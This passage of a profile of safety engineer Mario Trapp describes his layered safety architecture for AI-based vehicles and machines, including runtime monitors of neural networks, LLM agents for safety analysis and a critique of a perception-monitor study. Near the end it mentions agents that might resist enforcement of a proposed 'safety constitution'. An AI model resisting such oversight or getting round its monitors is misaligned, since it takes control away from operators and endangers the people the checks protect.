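Trapp's longest-running outside role, chairing the Safetronic conference, began before he moved to Munich. The publisher Hanser launched the annual conference on road vehicle safety in 2001 with about 50 participants. Trapp became its chairman ten years later, while still at IESE, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Focus on holistic safety for road vehicles*. A programme committee with experts from the car and rail industries started work at the same time.

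The conference dropped rail in 2012 to focus on applying ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. A year later it moved from Munich to Stuttgart, introduced English and began to invite submissions. IKS took over the conference from Hanser in the summer of 2021. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2021*, Trapp said he wanted to maintain its quality and its independence from manufacturers. About 60 people attended that year's conference in person and 40 online.

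Under IKS the subject widened from functional to "holistic" safety, which includes cybersecurity and cases where nothing has broken but the function is not good enough, such as a camera that works as designed and still misses a pedestrian. Attendance recovered to almost 150 in 2025, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2025*, against a peak of about 170. The 25th edition took place near Stuttgart on 18 and 19 November 2026 and was the sixth under the institute's management, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2026*.

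Fraunhofer IKS's *Program* for that edition lists Trapp as opening both days and giving an evening lecture on the conference's history. His committee included people from BMW, Bosch, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, Volvo and Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. The session on standards covered ISO 26262 and three newer documents, on AI, inadequate functions and automated driving. Its four speakers came from BMW, Bosch, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz, and three of them lead the relevant ISO groups or projects. Trapp therefore has regular contact with the people who write the standards. This doesn't amount to setting standards worldwide, though his staff may contribute to them.

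### Which posts he holds now

| Role | Since | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Executive director, Fraunhofer IKS | 2018 (acting), 2019 (permanent) | Conference programme, November 2026 |
| Professor, TUM | June 2022 | University profile and course pages, undated; papers dated 2026 |
| Chairman, Safetronic | About 2011 | Conference programme, November 2026 |
| Member, Bavarian AI Council | Not stated | His institute's profile of him, undated |
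| Member, economics ministry's expert panel on AI and data science | Not stated | His institute's profile of him, undated |

Trapp's directorship of Fraunhofer IKS is certain, and his professorship is nearly certain. There is little doubt that he also chairs Safetronic. The November programme doesn't mark anyone as chair, but it lists him first under "Chair and Program Committee", and he has given welcome speeches.

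The evidence for the two advisory posts is weaker, because it comes only from the profile on his own institute's website. Parts of that page are old, and it still refers to the "future" TUM school that his chair now belongs to. He may well still sit on both bodies, but no government source confirms it.

### The institute today

Reinhard Stolle is Trapp's deputy, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Institute management* page. The website's team section also names Jeanette Miriam Lorenz, Philipp Schleiß, Núria Mata, Gereon Weiß and Katie Fitch. Weiß wrote a paper on runtime safety management with Trapp and Daniel Schneider in 2018, Trapp's first year in Munich, so Trapp's collaboration with Kaiserslautern continued after he moved.

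IKS now works in five fields: automation, health, mobility, quantum computing and defence. It calls their shared approach "safe intelligence". In *What We Do*, the institute offers to help industrial companies with AI agents, from a first analysis of where they would be useful to a safety-certified architecture. It also develops software applications for quantum computing, and at the opening it showed how quantum computers could become parts of larger technical systems. One of its health projects uses large language models to track symptoms in women's health.

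This has little to do with cars and factories, and Fraunhofer's funding is a likely reason. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Engineering AI for safe systems*, basic public funding covers at most a third of Fraunhofer's contract research, and the institutes have to compete for the rest from companies and public clients. Bavaria had planned to support the institute's start-up for five years. To reach its goal of 200 employees, the institute needed customers outside the car industry too.

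Of the institute's fields, defence fits least easily with its origins. Fraunhofer IKS's *Software Defined Defense* proposes separating military software from the hardware it runs on, so that armed forces can update it quickly. In May 2026 the institute also described research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several autonomous systems learn by trial and error to coordinate without direct human instruction. The institute insists that humans keep the final say in critical decisions, but it also wants a system that has lost contact with its operator to be able to decide for itself, for example to abort a mission. These two demands are compatible as long as the system can only choose to stop, but they are much harder to reconcile if it has to continue the mission.

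## How does he propose to make machines that use AI safe?

Trapp's central claim is that engineers have to make the whole system safe, not only the AI inside it. He explained why in an undated Fraunhofer IKS interview, *We have to maintain a view of the overall safety concept*, which the institute also printed in its 2019/2020 magazine. He said that AI will always be more prone to error than conventional software, so the rest of the machine has to keep the AI's errors from hurting anyone. In *Why Safety Matters*, an article from before his TUM appointment, he called safe machine learning "technically infeasible today" and described the problem as one for safety engineers more than for AI researchers.

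A machine also has to be useful. Trapp pointed out that a car parked in a garage is safe, but nobody can rely on it to get anywhere. He thought people had wrongly treated safety and usefulness as alternatives, and he uses the term "safe intelligence" for the combination of the two.

In *Why Safety Matters*, Trapp wrote that new technology must not increase the risk to any road user, partly because pedestrians and cyclists bear that risk without having chosen it. If anyone weighs deaths caused against lives saved, the lives provably saved must outnumber the deaths by several orders of magnitude. A fleet of self-driving cars that prevented 1,000 deaths and caused 100 would fail this test, even though keeping it off the road would result in 900 more deaths. Trapp gives no argument for so high a ratio. Despite this strict standard, he rejected a ban on AI in safety-critical products because he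 expected global competition to bring AI into them anyway.

### The four levels and the "plus one"

In the interview, Trapp described four levels of protection:

1. Engineers make the AI itself more robust and easier to understand.
2. Conventional software monitors the AI and lets it operate the controls only after a positive check.
3. The system assesses the risk of its current situation while running, and adapts its safety concept to it.
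4. The manufacturer starts with a limited product, learns from data in the field, and extends the product's scope through frequent updates.

In *Resilience Revisited*, the slides of a September 2025 talk, Trapp (2025) gave an example of the first level. Instead of recognising a traffic sign in one step, a network detects separate concepts such as a round shape, a red border and each digit. Engineers can then see that only the digit 1 separates a 20 km/h limit from a 120 km/h limit, and protect that weak point. For stop signs, they can confirm the octagon with conventional image processing.

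The levels depend on each other. According to an unsigned article in Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe Intelligence Magazine 2019 / 2020*, a monitor that treats the AI as a black box either misses too much or raises too many false alarms, so the monitor needs information from the first level. Even a good monitor assumes the worst case, which Trapp said would make the product too expensive. The third level is meant to solve this problem.

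That article calls the whole scheme the "four plus one safety architecture". The extra level cuts across the other four and contains the methods for safety validation and quality assurance. A general-purpose safety architecture would cost too much for a cognitive system, so engineers have to tailor one to each product, which requires very efficient analysis methods.

### Assessing risk while the machine runs

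*Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (Trapp, Weiß and Schneider, 2018) introduced the framework behind the third level. The framework combines monitoring with safety models that the system can evaluate while it runs, so the system can optimise itself within safe limits. The paper is conceptual and applies the idea to a single car.

Conventional safety engineers rate each hazard in each situation by exposure (how often the situation occurs), controllability (how well people can avert harm) and severity. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. In his 2025 slides, Trapp used an adaptive cruise control that accelerates by itself:

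| Situation | Exposure | Controllability | Severity | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, stopping at a pedestrian crossing | E4 | C3 | S2 | C |
| Motorway | E4 | C1 | S3 | B |

At design time, engineers must plan for the worst case, so the function must meet level C everywhere. At runtime, the software can use maps, position and vehicle data to establish that the car is on a motorway. The city hazard then no longer applies, and level B is enough. For instance, if a fault has left the car with a sensor good enough only for level B, the cruise control could keep working until the car leaves the motorway.

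The software can also calculate the limits in a requirement. In Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023), Trapp criticised published formulas for safe distances that use one fixed value for braking, although a dry road allows much harder braking than snow. The following illustration, with invented figures, shows how much this matters. A car needs a distance of

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

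to stop from speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*. Suppose it must be able to stop within 20 metres and reacts in half a second.

- The designers assume a slippery road everywhere, with *a* = 3 m/s². The car may drive at no more than 34 km/h, even in dry weather.
- The car establishes at runtime that the road is dry, with *a* = 8 m/s². It may drive at 52 km/h and still stop in time.
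- The car wrongly concludes that a slippery road is dry. It drives at 52 km/h, needs 41 metres to stop, and is still doing about 41 km/h when it reaches the 20-metre mark.

The approach is meant to let machines move faster. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argued that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles fast and safe* added that passengers find today's test vehicles slow and hesitant. It announced LOPAAS, a project in which IKS, IESE and the University of York worked together on this problem.

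SINADRA, which Trapp published with Jan Reich of Fraunhofer IESE in 2020, is a more concrete method for estimating risk from the behaviour of other road users. It uses Bayesian networks, which update the probability of an event as evidence comes in. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, which Reich co-wrote, explains that formulas based only on physics ignore interactions between road users, which human drivers take into account.

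A small example with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose 2% of pedestrians at a certain kerb step into the road. Of those who do, 60% were looking away from the traffic, compared with 10% of those who stay put. If the car sees someone looking away, the probability that this person will step out is

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 11%.

The car can slow down for this pedestrian and drive on normally past the others.

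### The safety player and the counter-player

A car needs AI, and perhaps data from other vehicles or the cloud, to read people's intentions. Trapp wrote in his 2025 slides that safety engineers would not allow either in the safety-critical part of a car. He proposed dividing the work between two components.

The "safety player" handles only safety and is the last line of defence. The "counter-player" tries to make the drive as useful as possible while keeping the safety player from having to intervene. It may use AI because it is outside the safety-critical part. The safety player sends the counter-player an alertness value between 0 and 1 instead of a simple stop or go, so the counter-player can change its behaviour before an emergency stop becomes necessary.

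Trapp illustrated the benefit with a braking distance that falls from 24.1 to 9.6 metres. The slides do not give the speed, but the figures fit a car braking from 50 km/h at a fairly comfortable 4 m/s² and at 10 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. He objected that conservative monitors mix comfort with safety. If the safety player enforces only what is physically necessary, the counter-player can provide comfort by driving with foresight.

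With this arrangement, far less software needs the strictest assurance. But the safety player still needs information about how well the car can brake. On a slippery road 9.6 metres is far too short, so at least the estimate of the road surface has to stay inside the safety-critical part.

### How much the system may decide

In a four-part blog series published between September 2022 and January 2023, Trapp explained how to build resilient systems, which stay safe while being as useful as possible. The earlier parts discussed the term "resilience", complexity, and systems that adapt themselves. The last part added safety and sorted methods by how much they leave to the machine.

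The most cautious methods let the system choose only between configurations that engineers have worked out in advance. His 2005 thesis uses this approach, which he thought would give industry a large part of the gains available at little risk.

Other systems change their safety requirements as well. Trapp described a driverless shuttle that stops whenever a pedestrian comes too close. In a crowd it would never get moving again, so from a standstill it follows a different safety concept, in which it moves slowly into gaps and checks whether people notice it and step aside. A 2025 paper on "contextual safety concept trees", listed in *Mario Trapp*, continues this work on how a system can adapt safely.

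Trapp opposed letting a machine judge whether a risk is acceptable. He knew of no method that really did this, including those with "dynamic risk" in their names, and he was glad. In his own framework, the software evaluates exposure, controllability and severity by fixed rules. He wrote that "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow".

This answers the worry that a machine sets its own safety standard. It is less reassuring about mistakes, because even a correct rule can lead to an unsafe action if the estimate it receives is wrong. In the example above, the engineers would have approved the right braking formula, and the car would still have hit someone.

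### Two papers from 2025

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tried to predict when a camera-based object detector would fail. Aniket Salvi, a researcher at Trapp's chair, reserved the right to use the manuscript in his doctoral thesis, so the work is probably mostly his. Gereon Weiss of IKS also contributed.

They ran a publicly available detector on 8,753 images from a large driving dataset and recorded whether it missed objects. For each image they noted the weather, the type of road, the time of day and measures such as brightness and contrast. A learning program then grouped similar conditions, each group having a typical example, or prototype. An image with conditions **o** belongs to the group with prototype **p** to the degree

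μ = 1 / (1 + ‖**o** − **p**‖² / σ²),

where σ describes the spread of the group. The degree is 1 at the prototype and falls to one half at a distance of σ. Because membership is a matter of degree, the method is called "fuzzy". Each group has a rule for whether to trust the detector, and a person can read the rule and look at the example image.

The program found ten groups, and the detector was reliable in eight. Salvi and his co-authors turned those eight into a readable specification of where the car may use the detector. The specification covered 87% of the test images. One of the two excluded groups was clear nights on city streets with very poor visibility.

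They also calculated how often the detector would dangerously miss a stopped car ahead. Assuming that every miss causes a crash, they got a rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per camera image, or about one crash every three minutes at ten images a second. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since they say it takes 14 misses in a row to cause a crash. The calculation therefore shows how to build the safety argument, but gives little information about how safe the car would be.

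The final test compared the fuzzy monitor with four others, under the conditions that the specification allowed. All figures are shares of the images:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
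| Fuzzy monitor | 0.00% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The abstract states that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the others while keeping the system available. The figures support only the claim about availability. The monitor caught no hazardous misses, so having no monitor would have been equally safe and avoided the false alarms. Salvi and colleagues argued that little was left to gain because the specification had already excluded the bad conditions, but the other monitors caught some misses under the same specification.

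The test is also too small to settle much, since the rates imply only about eleven hazardous misses. By the paper's definitions, the misses caught and the misses left should add up to the same total for every monitor, but they do not. The readable specification is more convincing than the test results.

*Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025), also co-written by Trapp, deals with inputs unlike anything in the training data. Developers can't collect examples of everything unfamiliar, so the paper's method, Feature Mixing, creates artificial ones. It randomly selects some of the features that a network has computed from each of two kinds of sensor data and swaps them. The result resembles neither normal input nor pure noise, and the network can learn from it to recognise unfamiliar cases. Training needs many such examples, so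 it is useful that the method is very fast.

### Language models as assistants to safety engineers

The cross-cutting level of the architecture needs efficient analysis methods, and Trapp now looks to generative AI for some of them. In the Fraunhofer IKS interview *We combine the strengths of GPT with those of established safety tools*, he and Florian Geissler, a senior scientist at the institute, introduced the Safety Companion, an AI agent that helps engineers analyse complex systems. Trapp also warned that generative models give inconsistent and sometimes invented answers, and that checking these can take more work than the models save.

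The Companion therefore uses the language model for only some tasks. Geissler, who is close to the implementation, explained that the agent breaks a problem into tasks and decides which ones go to the model. It can pass critical ones to conventional software. If an engineer changes a component and asks whether the system is still safe, the model can interpret the question and find the relevant documents, while an established tool recalculates the fault tree. The engineer reviews the result and remains responsible for it.

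*Concept-Guided LLM Agents for Human-AI Safety Codesign* (2024) describes part of the technique, in which an agent leads the model through a series of very small decisions, each with few options. It does this because a model's chain of reasoning can drift from the required rules, and because the more tools a model has, the less accurately it picks the right one. The 2025 fault-tree paper by Shentu and Trapp belongs to the same line of work.

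By 2026 the institute was offering similar help for AI agents in factories. Fraunhofer IKS's *Do you trust your AI agent?* claims that AI support can cut the time for a hazard and risk assessment "from weeks to hours", depending on complexity, but cites no project or measurement to support this. At a trade fair in June 2026, visitors could mark hazards in a production scene and compare their results with those of an ordinary agent and a safeguarded one.

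Fraunhofer IKS's *Trustworthy AI Agents for Industry* applies Trapp's central claim to language models. The institute assures the process around the model rather than the model itself, using runtime monitoring, predictable fallback functions and clear points at which a human takes over. It promises customers that they can switch to a newer model without recertification. That promise can only hold if the safeguards also catch the new model's errors, which may be of kinds that nobody tested the safeguards against.

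All these proposals rely on a human who really checks. Trapp raised this problem in his 2025 slides, asking whether people would admit to clicking "approved" without reading. Surveys can't show whether people really check, so he and his colleagues plan to measure attention and workload with brain-computer interfaces.

### Whether the safeguards can be trusted

The most serious difficulty is that monitors and risk estimates need assurance too. Salvi and his co-authors cited earlier research suggesting that monitors that check a neural network's input may be no better than random ones, and their own results partly confirmed this. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, by Trapp's former colleagues in Kaiserslautern, supports the approach but lists further unsolved problems, such as which risk factors matter and how to combine them into a boundary between safe and unsafe. It also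 calls for research on how errors in AI-based perception affect the risk estimate.

Trapp proposes keeping the part that needs strict assurance small, as with the safety player. This works well where a simple physical check is enough, but less well where the check depends on recognising a person, because the safety-critical part then needs AI again. In his slides, he suggests adding a second detector that looks for body parts to confirm what the first one found. This helps as long as the two don't fail on the same images.

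Unforeseen conditions are even harder to handle. In *Rethinking Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems*, David Halasz and Barbora Buhnova of Masaryk University, who have no apparent connection with Trapp, argued that systems must move from reacting to predictable scenarios to adapting to unpredictable ones. Trapp agrees that engineers can't anticipate every situation, but his runtime rules have the same limit as ConSerts. Adapting to rain and darkness doesn't help a car when it meets a hazard unrelated to either.

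He relies on the fourth level for such cases. In *Why Safety Matters*, he advised against general standards for safe AI until engineers know more. He proposed a separate safety case for each product, with tight restrictions that engineers loosen as they gain experience. In his 2025 slides, he added that the current version of a product can collect evidence in the background for the next version. In *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*, Fraunhofer IKS now offers companies such monitoring of design assumptions and safe updates over the air. This is a sensible way to introduce a risky technology, but somebody has to encounter an unknown hazard before the manufacturer can learn from it. Tight restrictions can reduce the danger, but they cannot fully achieve Trapp's aim of letting engineers learn "without endangering anyone".

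### Statements on highly capable AI

In the articles, interviews and slides discussed here, Trapp deals with machines that have a defined task, such as cars, robots and medical devices. In them he does not address the risk that people could lose control of highly capable AI, and his warnings about language models are about wrong answers in engineering work.

His 2025 slides end with a thought experiment about a large number of autonomous agents that are connected to each other and work with people, with no central point responsible for safety. He asked why anyone would expect the methods used for the cover of a saw blade to work there. He suggested that such a system resembles a society and might need a "safety constitution". Operators and policymakers would write its laws, some components would enforce them, and a judicial body could ban offending systems or their manufacturers. He presented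 this as something to "at least consider" and did not say how the enforcing components would stop an agent that resisted them.
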